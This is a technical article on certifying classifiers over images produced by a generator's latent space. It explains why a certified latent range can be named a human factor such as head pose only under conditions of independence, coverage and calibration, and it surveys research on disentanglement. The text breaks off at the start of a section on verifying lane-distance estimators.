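# Using disentangled latent directions to give verified regions a human meaning

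## Certifying a network over images that a generator produces

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in a set, even an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The field developed around image classifiers after researchers showed in the early 2010s that a change too small for a person to notice can change the label a classifier gives an image. Most proofs since then have ruled out such label changes for images close to one particular photograph. A more recent kind of proof covers changes that people can name, such as a turned head or a darker street, by attaching an image generator to the network under test.

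### The pixel ball and what lies outside it

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every point of a region. The usual region is the pixel ball around a photograph x, which contains all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small number ε. The usual property is that the classifier f gives every image in the ball the same label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes current practice in a yearly contest where verification programs run on shared problems. For ordinary photographs, the contest's radii mostly lie between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range, so a pixel may change by one to eight levels out of 255.

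If the head in a portrait turns by three degrees, some pixels along the edge between dark hair and a pale wall switch from hair to wall, a jump of perhaps 150 levels. One such pixel is enough to put the new picture outside the ball. In the MetaRoom contest problems, a camera in a room rotates slightly. The problem file lists the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the task is to prove that the label holds for every combination of values in those ranges. The better programs solve 99 of the 100 problems, but the rotations are on the order of 0.00025 degree, about 12,000 times smaller than the three-degree turn.

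Enlarging the ball does not help. At a radius of 128/255, the ball around every photograph contains the same uniform grey image, so a classifier that passed the test for both a cat and a dog would have to give that image both labels. The underlying problem is that a ball lets each pixel change independently, whereas a change in lighting or weather affects many pixels together. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) abandons pixel balls for this reason.

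For some changes, we can avoid this by writing the change as a formula and verifying the formula together with the classifier. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this with a tool named Semantify-NN. In the simplest case, a change in brightness and contrast multiplies each pixel value x by 1 + c, adds b, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Most of the networks in question consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, and the clipping equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) with t = (1 + c)x + b. The change is therefore a small network layer that can be placed in front of the classifier, which reduces the input from thousands of pixels to the two numbers b and c.

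The same method works for hue, saturation, lightness and the rotation of an image about its centre, and it brought large gains in 2019. On one classifier of small colour photographs, using a separate range for each pixel gave an average certified hue shift of under 2 degrees of the colour wheel. Adding the extra layer and splitting the hue range into pieces raised this to about 58 degrees, while a grid search found the label changing at about 87. Rotation was harder. It was certified in steps of half a degree, each with 100 finer subdivisions, and on a similar classifier the certified rotation reached about 15 degrees, while the grid search first found a label change at about 38.

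Turning a head in depth has no such formula, because it can uncover an ear that the photograph does not contain, whereas rotating a flat picture only moves existing pixels. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, also class weather conditions and facial features as changes without a workable closed-form description. They describe the change with a text prompt ("a photo of triangular gyoza") and shift the image's embedding, its vector inside a model that matches pictures with text, towards the prompt. This method needs no new training data, but it applies only to such models and produces no picture of the changed object to inspect. The older and more general approach is to fit a model to many photographs of faces and use it to generate the missing ear.

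### Generators and the composed network

A generator is a neural network G that turns a short vector of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The set of all codes it accepts is its latent space. A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs G with an encoder, a second network that compresses a photograph into a code. Training teaches G to rebuild the photograph from its code and keeps the codes distributed roughly like a bell curve, so that a random code also produces a sensible image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder and instead trains G alongside a discriminator, a network that classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts G so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

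StyleGAN, a GAN that Nvidia researchers introduced in 2018 and that became a standard generator of faces, has two latent spaces, Z and W. StyleGAN samples a random code z from a fixed bell curve in Z, and a small mapping network turns z into a vector w in W. This vector controls every layer of the part that draws the image. Unlike the fixed distribution in Z, the distribution in W can adapt to the training photographs, and StyleGAN's designers found single attributes easier to separate there.

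A conditional generator takes labels as extra inputs. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained one on images from a camera on an aircraft's wing, using the aircraft's position and heading on the runway as labels. The generator also takes two other numbers, the residual latent, which represent whatever the labels leave out, such as how much of the dashed centre line is in view.

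Feed the generator's image to the network under test, and the pair forms one network, f(G(z)), which runs from latent codes to outputs. This is the composed network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the step as rewiring the output of one network to the input of the other, and there is nothing more to it, since all the weights stay as they were. The statement to prove is then:

*for all z in S, f(G(z)) satisfies P.*

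Here S is the latent region, usually a box (a range for each coordinate of z) or a line segment between two codes. P is a property of the output, such as "the score for this label is the highest" or "the steering angle stays within set limits". This is useful because S is small and easy to write down, yet the images generated from it can differ from one another by hundreds of brightness levels. For example, the runway controller of Katz and colleagues takes 128 pixels as input, while the composed network takes four numbers.

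Existing verification programs can handle a composed network much like any other, and three problem sets in the 2026 contest have this form:

| Problem set | Generator | Network behind it | Settled by the best programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | road scene at a given distance from the car ahead | estimator of that distance | 20 of 21 |
| LinearizeNN | runway view of Katz and colleagues | taxiing controller | 60 of 60 |
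| Distribution shift | sheared handwritten digit | digit classifier | 72 of 72 |

"Settled" cases include refutations as well as proofs. In the road-scene set, the best programs found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Those networks have up to 68 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle it was a few years ago. The low dimension of S helps a good deal, because a program can cut a box with four or five coordinates into many small boxes and treat each separately. This is infeasible for the 150,528 pixel values of a full-size photograph.

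### How the proof goes

A verification method is sound if it never reports a proof while some point of S breaks the property. It is complete if it also finds a proof whenever the property holds. Nearly all tools aim for soundness, because it is what makes the result a certificate. Completeness takes more time. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Incomplete methods are quicker but may return "unknown", which is no evidence against the network. Even the strongest tools run out of time on some pixel balls. Ladner and colleagues report a run in which α,β-CROWN, the winning program, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and left 2,994 unsolved.

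The leading programs combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation starts from the range of each coordinate of z and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the outputs of f. The simplest version keeps only these intervals, as in the proof that *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) gives for latent boxes, and so loses track of which pixels move together. Suppose one pixel equals 0.5 + z and its neighbour 0.5 − z, with z between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is always 1, but intervals let each pixel vary separately from 0.4 to 0.6, so the computed range for the sum is 0.8 to 1.2. Linear bound propagation stores each pixel as an expression in z, so z cancels and the sum is exactly 1. For the same reason, it is better to verify f(G(z)) in one piece than to enclose the generated images in a box and then verify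 f on the box. The bounds still loosen at each ReLU whose input can fall on either side of zero, because the method replaces the bend with straight lines above and below it. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) reports that convex relaxations, the family that includes these bounds, were too loose to prove anything useful about interpolations between generated images, since even the tightest convex set around them may include many nonsensical pictures. Branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting S, or the two cases of a ReLU, and bounding each part separately.

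If S is a line segment, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact method. A linear layer maps a segment to a segment, and a ReLU layer bends it only where some unit's input crosses zero. Finding that point takes one division. For example, a unit whose input is −1 at one end and 2 at the other crosses zero a third of the way along. Cutting the segment at these points leaves straight pieces, which pass through the next layer in the same way. The final output of f is a chain of straight pieces, and checking P at their endpoints is sound and complete for typical properties. For l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces is at most of the order of d to the power l, which is polynomial in d for a fixed depth, whereas a bound for full-dimensional regions starts from 2 to the power d for a single layer. In practice most units never switch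 along the segment, and the computation often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. The method requires both G and f to be piecewise linear, and its result covers only the segment, not nearby points.

Randomized smoothing certifies a network by sampling its outputs instead of analyzing its weights. It defines a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the code z many times, runs each noisy code through the composed network, and outputs the label that wins the vote. A theorem that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 bounds how far z can move before the vote can change. The safe radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies the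 theorem in a generator's latent space. The method works with any architecture because it only needs to run the networks. Brau and colleagues note that each prediction takes a great many runs and that the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. The certificate also applies only to the voting classifier, so it covers f only if f is deployed with the vote.

### What the proof covers

Whichever method produces it, the certificate covers only the images that G can produce from S. It excludes any photograph that G cannot reproduce, even one that differs from the starting image by half a degree of pose. Applying the result to photographs requires assuming that generated images resemble real ones, which Katz and colleagues checked by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image their generator can produce. It also requires a latent code for the photograph. Yuan, Wang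 and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, treat finding this code as well studied, but a GAN has no encoder, so its user has to search for the code. The correct label also has to stay the same across S, because the certificate shows that the prediction is stable but doesn't show that it is correct.

Even if all of that holds, the verification program receives only ranges of numbers, and it would accept a meaningless box as readily as a meaningful one. The words "robust to pose" come from a person who looked at how the images change along a direction in latent space and named that direction. An attribute direction like this can be entangled, meaning that it changes two or more factors at once. Yuan and colleagues warn that when a generator interpolates between two faces turned different ways, the gender may change along with the angle. If it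 does, a proof over that segment is still valid, but "robust to pose" is the wrong name for it. The proof also does not show that S contains every view within, say, ten degrees, or which latent distance corresponds to ten degrees. Calling S "a change of pose" therefore needs justification beyond the proof.

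## When a certified latent range means a change of pose and nothing else

Whether a latent region can be called "pose" depends on the images in it, so we need a way to measure the pose in an image without using the generator. Let φ be a map from an image to the true value of every factor in the scene, such as the pose in degrees, the light level and the hair colour. Nobody has φ for photographs. Rendered scenes come close, because the graphics software stores the factors behind each picture. For real faces, the best substitutes are a measuring rig or a trained estimator, and both make errors. φ may not even exist. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calls the map an oracle encoder and assumes that the image determines every factor exactly. This assumption can fail, since a grey wall under a strong lamp can give the same picture as a white wall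 under a weak one.

### Independence, coverage and calibration

Let x₀ be the starting image and S the latent region, and suppose the intended claim is "robust to pose changes of up to 30 degrees". Call an image a pure turn of x₀ if its pose lies within 30 degrees of x₀'s and φ gives it the same value as x₀ for every other factor. The three conditions are then:

- Independence: for every z in S, φ(G(z)) equals φ(x₀) in every factor except pose.
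- Coverage: for every pure turn x of x₀, some z in S has G(z) = x.
- Calibration: there is a known function c such that the pose of G(z) is c(z) degrees for every z in S.

A proof about every pure turn needs coverage, which means S must contain all of them. If it does, and the classifier is right on all of S, then the classifier is right on every pure turn, whatever else S contains. Without coverage, the proof still holds for S, but the classifier may be wrong on some pure turn outside S.

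A counterexample needs independence. If only the pose varies within S, an image in S that breaks the classifier shows that turning the head breaks it. Without independence, the cause may be the light. (Yuan and colleagues also use the word, but for changes with orthogonal directions in latent space, which is a different condition.)

Expressing a certified latent range in degrees requires calibration. A proof over z₁ from −1 to 1 supports "up to 30 degrees" only if one unit of z₁ turns the head by at least 30 degrees. The ratio may also vary with the starting pose, so one unit might turn a frontal face by 30 degrees and a near-profile by 10.

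Real generators won't meet these conditions exactly, so a usable report needs tolerances, such as "the light stays within 0.05 of its starting value". Small deviations matter little for a counterexample, because the image is still almost a pure turn. They matter more for a proof, because a classifier that is right on a generated image can be wrong on a pure turn that differs from it by a few brightness levels. The verifier can account for this by allowing a small pixel ball around each generated image, but that brings back the thousands of pixel inputs that the generator had removed.

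Somebody also has to decide what counts as one factor. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a formal answer based on symmetry transformations, which are changes such as moving an object or altering its colour that leave other aspects of the world alone. These changes form a group, a set whose members we can combine and undo. Suppose the group splits into subgroups, one for position and one for colour. A representation is disentangled with respect to that split if it has a separate subspace for each subgroup, affected only by that subgroup's changes. Under this definition, a factor may need several coordinates, and the same representation can be disentangled under one split and entangled under another.

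A head's pose cannot be split into an independent rotation for each axis, because the order of the rotations matters. Turning an object about a vertical axis and then tilting it about a horizontal one gives a different pose from tilting it first. If both angles are 10 degrees, the two poses differ by about 1.7 degrees, and if both are 30 degrees, they differ by about 15 degrees. A region for full head pose should therefore be a three-dimensional set. A range for "yaw" alone is clear only if the report fixes the order of the rotations or holds the other two at zero. The example that follows avoids the problem by letting the head turn only about the vertical axis.

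### A segment that turns the head and changes the light

Take a generator with two latent coordinates that produces portraits beside a window, where faces pointing towards the window catch more light. Its images have pose p and light l given by

*p = z₁ and l = 0.4·z₁ + z₂.*

One unit of pose p is a 30-degree turn towards the window, and l = 0 is the light in the starting portrait, whose code is (0, 0). Someone moves z₁ from −1 to 1, sees the head turn from one side to the other, names the direction "pose", and certifies the segment with z₁ in [−1, 1] and z₂ = 0. The calibration is perfect, since z₁ = 1 is a 30-degree turn. But the light also drifts by 0.4 each way, which is easy to miss while the whole head is moving.

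Suppose a classifier errs when p − l exceeds 0.9, which happens when a face points towards the window but stays dark. On the segment, l is always 0.4·p, so p − l equals 0.6·z₁ and never exceeds 0.6. The verifier therefore returns a sound proof. But if the person turns 30 degrees under unchanged light, then p = 1 and l = 0, so p − l = 1 and the classifier errs. It errs on every pure turn beyond 27 degrees towards the window. The portrait at 30 degrees has the code (1, −0.4), which is not on the segment. The segment and the set of pure turns have only the starting portrait in common.

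A leak of pose into light smaller than 0.4 can also cause this. With l = 0.1·z₁ + z₂, the value of p − l on the segment would stop at exactly 0.9, and the false assurance would remain.

A classifier that errs when l exceeds 0.3 has the opposite problem. On the segment, l passes 0.3 as soon as z₁ passes 0.75, so the verifier returns a counterexample at a turn of just over 22.5 degrees. A pure turn keeps l at 0 and never causes this error. A team that took the counterexample as a failure on pose would collect more photographs of turned heads, which would not fix the classifier's weakness to bright light.

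### Two repairs and their price

One repair is to change the direction. A code of the form t·(1, −0.4) has p = t and l = 0.4·t − 0.4·t = 0, so as t runs from −1 to 1 the segment contains every pure turn up to 30 degrees and nothing else. All three conditions hold. The verifier now finds the failure beyond 27 degrees in the classifier that errs on dark turned faces, and proves that the classifier that errs in bright light is safe on this segment.

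This correction adds no work for the verifier. The region is still a line segment, so the exact method of Sotoudeh and Thakur still applies if both networks are piecewise linear. The extra work is in finding the number 0.4, which requires accurate measurements of the light in images along z₁. An estimate of 0.3 gives the direction (1, −0.3), which leaves l = 0.1·t, enough to produce the false proof again. In a real generator the leak will probably also change along the way, so the path that changes only the pose is a curve. A straight segment with the right correction at its start can still drift off that curve, and following it takes a chain of short segments with new measurements for each.

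The other repair is to keep the axes and certify a box with both coordinates in [−1, 1]. An image with pose p and light l has the code z₁ = p and z₂ = l − 0.4·p. When |p| ≤ 1 and |l| ≤ 0.6, |z₂| is at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the box contains every pose up to 30 degrees either way at every light level from −0.6 to 0.6. This includes the pure turns, so a proof over the box would support the claim about pose and a stronger claim about pose and light together.

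But the box doesn't satisfy independence. Light reaches 1.4 in it, at z₁ = z₂ = 1, so the classifier that fails in bright light again has a counterexample that has nothing to do with turning the head.

| Region | Classifier that errs when p − l > 0.9 | Classifier that errs when l > 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original segment, z₂ = 0 | proof | counterexample |
| Corrected segment along (1, −0.4) | counterexample | proof |
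| Box, both coordinates in [−1, 1] | counterexample | counterexample |
| True behaviour on pure turns up to 30 degrees | errs beyond 27 degrees | never errs |

Using the box requires less knowledge than using the corrected direction. To cover the pure turns, it is enough to know that the leak is at most 0.4, because then z₂ in [−0.4, 0.4] suffices, provided that z₁ and z₂ together control pose and light. If turning the head also lengthened the hair, the box would need the coordinate that governs hair as well. However, the box takes more computation to verify. Cutting the segment into pieces 0.1 long gives 20 pieces, while cutting each side of the box into 20 gives 400. With five coordinates it would be 3.2 million. Branch and bound splits unevenly and needs fewer pieces, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

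To find out whether a counterexample from the box is useful, someone can measure its lighting. If the lighting is close to the starting value, the counterexample is a genuine failure of pose. Otherwise it is weak evidence about pose, and the search has to continue.

### Why photographs alone don't give the direction

Both repairs rely on facts about φ. Training on unlabelled photographs alone would be much easier, but with the usual Gaussian code it need not produce a generator with pose on one axis and light on another, however many photographs are used. A short argument shows this.

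The density of a two-dimensional Gaussian code is (1/2π)·exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance of z from the origin. Suppose a generator G is perfectly disentangled, with p = z₁ and l = z₂. Rotate the code by an angle θ:

*u₁ = cos θ·z₁ + sin θ·z₂ and u₂ = −sin θ·z₁ + cos θ·z₂.*

A rotation changes neither areas nor distances from the origin, so u has exactly the same distribution as z. A second generator G′ can rotate its code back and then apply G. The extra rotation is a matrix multiplication, so it can be included in the first layer's weights. Given Gaussian codes, G′ produces every image exactly as often as G does, so no number of photographs can distinguish the two. In the coordinates of G′, however, p = cos θ·u₁ − sin θ·u₂ and l = sin θ·u₁ + cos θ·u₂. At θ = 45 degrees, one unit of u₁ turns the head by 0.71 units, or about 21 degrees, and also raises the light by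 0.71 units. G′ still has a pure pose direction, (cos θ, −sin θ), but θ can't be determined from the images.

This doesn't depend on the distribution being Gaussian. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, give the general construction, which goes back to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999). It stretches each coordinate until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates the coordinates, and then undoes the stretching.

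Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned the idea into a theorem about disentanglement. If a latent code z has a density and two or more independent coordinates, then infinitely many invertible maps f of the latent space onto itself leave its distribution unchanged. Yet almost everywhere, every coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z. Every disentangled generator therefore has a completely entangled counterpart that produces the same images. The paper concludes that disentangled representations cannot be learned without supervision unless both the models and the data have some extra structure.

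The methods of the day might still have happened to have the right structure. To find out, the same team trained more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of the VAE, each with six settings of its main hyperparameter and 50 random seeds, on seven data sets of simple shapes and toy objects. They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a model with a good seed and a bad setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

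The more worrying result for certification is that label-free quantities such as reconstruction error did not reliably track disentanglement, which makes them a poor guide for picking a good run. Another approach was to choose the setting that scored best on labelled data and reuse it elsewhere. This matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time when the data set and measure stayed the same, but only 54.9% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, when both changed. So someone who trains such a model on unlabelled faces may well get a clean pose axis, but can't confirm it without labels.

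These results date from 2018 and concern small VAEs. The theorem still applies, since it holds for any generator with an independent latent code, but later work has narrowed down which extra structure is enough.

### What brings the axes back

A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that produce the same data distribution must have the same latent coordinates, apart from differences that are considered harmless. These usually include the order of the coordinates and a separate stretching of each one. The stretching matters for certification because calibration has to determine it. Even a perfect identifiability theorem of this kind would establish a pose axis but not how many degrees each unit represents.

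Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties and worked out what different kinds of supervision, such as labels and pairs, guarantee. A coordinate is consistent with pose if fixing it fixes the pose, whatever the other coordinates do. It is restricted to pose if changing it changes nothing but the pose, which is essentially independence. Neither property implies the other. In the window example, z₁ is consistent with pose, since p = z₁, but not restricted to pose, since changing it also moves the light.

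Their theorem covers generators that learn to match the training data together with one of three kinds of information about pose: a pose label for each image, pairs of images that share a pose, or a ranking of two images by pose. Each kind guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness.

A conditional generator with accurate pose labels can have perfect calibration and still fail independence. Let z₁ be the labelled pose, and let z₂ and z₃ be Gaussian coordinates that carry the light and the background. The generator could rotate the pair (z₂, z₃) by an angle that depends on z₁ before drawing the image. The light and background would still have the right distribution for each pose, so the generator would fit the labelled data perfectly. But moving z₁ with z₂ and z₃ held fixed would change both the light and the background.

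Pairs of images that differ only in pose do guarantee restrictiveness. An example is two photographs of the same person under the same lamp with the head in different positions. Combining such pairs with pose labels gives both properties. If the generator also reproduces the image distribution, pose is an invertible function of its own coordinate alone.

Shu and colleagues tested this with GANs on five data sets, and the results mostly followed the theory. Across 864 models, each trained with supervision for just one of the two properties, consistency and restrictiveness were quite strongly positively correlated, which the theory does not predict. They attribute this to the networks' own tendencies and suspect that it has misled people into thinking that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle it. Such labels often seem to be enough, but this isn't guaranteed.

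Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) is the problem of recovering hidden independent factors from a nonlinear mixture of them. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proved that the factors become identifiable if each observation comes with an extra, auxiliary variable, such as the time of recording, and the factors are independent once that variable is known. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extended the approach to VAEs.

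This is because a rotation leaves a circular distribution unchanged but tilts an elliptical one. Suppose pose and light both have variance 1 in the morning, but light has variance 4 in the afternoon. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees fits the morning data equally well. In the afternoon, however, the rotated coordinates have a covariance of 1.5, so they aren't independent and the model excludes them. This works only if the extra variable, here the time of day, changes the factors' distributions enough. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states this requirement as "sufficiently diverse conditional distributions". Portraits all taken in one room at one hour don't meet it.

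Restricting the generator G to a particular class of functions may rule out some of its entangled twins. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists classes used in earlier work, such as angle-preserving, nearly linear, piecewise affine and additive functions. None of these obviously describes photography. Two results from 2026 use looser conditions.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions. This means that if you list the pixel changes caused by a tiny move in pose and those caused by a tiny move in light, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, the sum must be zero at every point. This condition alone isn't sufficient, because different sets of factors can satisfy it. For example, a ball's position on a field can be described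 by x–y coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre, and both have perpendicular directions. So they also require that every combination of factor values can occur, and add a technical condition on how the factors interact. Under these conditions, the factors are identifiable up to order and stretching, even if they are statistically dependent.

This fits with *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), which states more cautiously that recovering identifiability requires extra structure and that perpendicularity isn't known to be enough by itself.

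Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data as well as those with it but failed to recover the factors, while the constrained models came much closer, often nearly perfectly. The result also helps to explain why VAEs sometimes disentangle without any help. The standard VAE encoder gives each coordinate a separate uncertainty, which pushes the generator towards perpendicular effects. With a more flexible encoder, the average on a common disentanglement score for pictures of coloured 3D shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18, although the standard model's scores varied a lot between seeds.

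Pose and light can fail to meet the condition. Suppose a stronger lamp multiplies every pixel value by the same factor. The pixel changes from brightening are then proportional to the image itself, and their dot product with the changes from turning the head is proportional to the rate at which the sum of squared pixel values changes as the head turns. If turning brings dark hair into view, that sum falls, so the two effects are not perpendicular. Head angle and overall picture brightness are perpendicular coordinates for such images, but changing the angle while holding overall brightness fixed means turning up the lamp to make up for the hair. A method that looks for perpendicular effects could therefore settle on a "pose" that includes a lighting change, the same fault as in the window example.

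Manring and Huang instead assume that the hidden factors follow a distribution with a kink, such as the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its centre. They also assume that the generator is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near any point. Each factor's kink lies along a flat sheet in latent space where that factor takes its central value. An analytic map can neither create nor remove a kink, so any change to an alternative set of coordinates must map these sheets onto each other. This rules out rotations, except those that only swap or flip axes.

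With 15 factors, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.965 for Laplace factors and 0.514 for Gaussian ones in one of Manring and Huang's two artificial mixtures. With five factors, the correlation was 0.944 for the smooth tanh activation but only 0.143 for a leaky ReLU, which is made of two straight pieces. A generator built to satisfy this theorem can't be piecewise linear, which rules out the exact segment method. Manring and Huang also cite an earlier theorem that works for piecewise-linear generators, with a mixture of Gaussians as the latent distribution. Recovery also failed, with a correlation of 0.484, when they cut off the tails of the Laplace distribution. The theorem formally covers that case, but on a bounded range a smooth network can come very close to imitating a rotation. Head angles are bounded too, and there's no particular reason why their distribution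 in a photo collection should have a kink.

They also trained a VAE on photographs of celebrities and found several coordinates with a clear meaning. Those images have no ground truth to check against, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the artificial data.

Photographs alone can give the pose direction if the world meets certain conditions, but nobody has shown that faces, light and pose meet them. Labelling a certificate "pose" therefore still requires some measurements of pose and of whatever else might change with it, though perhaps not many.

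### Training data in which pose and light go together

The leak of 0.4 in the window example most likely comes from the photographs. If people facing the window are usually brighter, pose and light are correlated in the training set. Suppose pose is Gaussian with variance 1, and light is 0.4 times pose plus an independent Gaussian term of variance 1. Their correlation is then 0.37. The generator with p = z₁ and l = 0.4·z₁ + z₂ reproduces this distribution exactly from independent Gaussian coordinates. A disentangled generator with independent coordinates would produce dark window-facing portraits too often.

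Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved this in general in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the true factors are correlated and the latent coordinates are independent, a model can match the data distribution only if it is entangled. Training therefore favors an entangled generator, whereas with independent factors a disentangled generator and its entangled equivalents fit the data equally well.

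In the accompanying experiments, they trained 4,260 models on pictures in which they had deliberately correlated one pair of factors, such as object size and viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, one latent coordinate typically followed the correlation line, changing both factors together, while another moved across it. Their entanglement score for the correlated pair was 0.38 at the strongest setting, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. The correlated pair's score fell to 0.13 at the weakest correlation they tried and 0.08 with none.

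They tested a repair similar to the corrected direction, which used linear regression on a few labelled images to predict the true factors from a trained model's two entangled coordinates. With 100 labels the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and more labels barely helped. At the next strongest correlation, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, about the level of an uncorrelated pair. In the window example, this means estimating the 0.4 from only 100 portraits of known pose and light. Linear regression failed in some settings, for example with factors such as colour that have no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better still, and often gave perfect scores even though the pairs kept the correlation.

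Neither repair can make the generator produce images it never learned to make. Suppose light follows pose much more tightly, as l = 0.4·z₁ + 0.05·z₂. A pure turn of 30 degrees now needs z₂ = −8, which is eight standard deviations from the centre and almost never sampled in training. The corrected direction still exists mathematically, but we don't know whether G draws a believable dark face there. Träuble and colleagues found some reason for optimism in one model they examined closely. It reproduced combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data, and the codes for those combinations extended the existing pattern in a regular way. However, those images showed simple rendered rooms, and a portrait generator can fail in many more ways.

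Later work has mostly tried to drop the requirement that coordinates be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) showed that correlated factors can't be encoded in statistically independent parts of a code, even with full labels, and proposed independence conditional on the labelled factors instead. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every combination of values be possible, not that all combinations be equally common. Its method improved one standard score by up to 61% in experiments with more than 20,000 models. Simon and colleagues use much the same requirement in their theorem. They let the model learn the latent distribution instead of fixing an independent one, and in their tests it recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones. Data can still fail the requirement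 that every combination be possible, as a photo collection with no dark window-facing portraits does.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that correlating one, two or three pairs of factors lowered its method's overall disentanglement score from 0.84 to about 0.80. This small drop is hard to interpret, because Träuble and colleagues found that scores taken over all factors don't reveal the entanglement of a single pair.

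### What a disentanglement score can't certify

Most disentanglement scores compare a model's codes with known factors over a data set. DCI, one of the most common, trains a predictor for each factor and checks whether each latent coordinate matters for predicting only one factor. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with its best-matching coordinate and averages the correlations. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the 12,000-model study, noted that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

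Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on artificial codes whose quality they knew in advance. Every score failed in at least one ordinary setting. They proved that MCC approaches its maximum of 1 for an entangled code as the factors become highly correlated, so it overrates codes most when correlated data cause the most trouble. MCC also gave 1 to a code that kept one factor and discarded the rest, and 0.83 to pure noise when there were only twice as many samples as latent coordinates. DCI erred in the opposite direction, giving near-zero scores to entangled codes that had lost no information.

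Even a flawless score would be an average, though, while a certificate covers every point of a region. Shu and colleagues score independence by dividing the average squared change in light when only z₁ is redrawn by the average squared difference in light between two random images, and subtracting the result from 1. The window generator, with independent coordinates of variance 1, gets a fairly high score of 1 − 0.32/2.32, or 0.86, even though the region led to the wrong answer about both classifiers.

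Even a much higher average score can hide a small range where lighting changes with pose. Suppose z₁ is uniform on [−1, 1] and l = z₂, with variance 1, except that l jumps up by 1 once z₁ passes 0.98. This affects only 1% of the poses, and the score is 0.99, yet every generated turn beyond 29.4 degrees comes with a large lighting change. A verifier has to cover the whole segment, including that 1%. There it may find a counterexample that has nothing to do with pose, or return a proof that leaves out pure turns beyond 29.4 degrees.

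In real face generators too, changing one attribute can change others. Researchers have measured this leakage, but those measurements are also averages over sampled images. To bound the worst point, we could attach a light estimator to the generator in place of the classifier and use the verifier to compute bounds on its output over all of S. This would be an ordinary verification problem on a composed network. The bounds would apply to the estimated light, so they would be only as good as the estimator is on generated faces.

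## Lane distance, heading and steering action as the labels of a region

If every training image comes with a measurement of the factor, the generator can take that measurement as an input, and there is no need to search for a latent direction. A range of the input is then a range in metres or degrees. Researchers working on cars and aircraft adopted this approach early, because a simulator records where the vehicle is in every image it renders.

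### A box in metres and radians

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) tried to prove that a small network's estimates of a car's distance from a lane marking are never far off. They collected 10,000 images in AirSim, a driving simulator, and labelled each with the distance d in metres from the camera to the line and the yaw θ, the angle in radians between the camera's direction and the line. They cropped every image, reduced it to black and white and shrank it to 16×16 pixels. They then trained a generator, which they call a decoder, to reproduce each image from its two labels. The training was supervised, with no discriminator, and the generator had no random input. They trained a separate network P to estimate d from the image.

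For a cell B, a small rectangle of distances and yaws, the statement to prove is:

*for all (d, θ) in B, |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25.*

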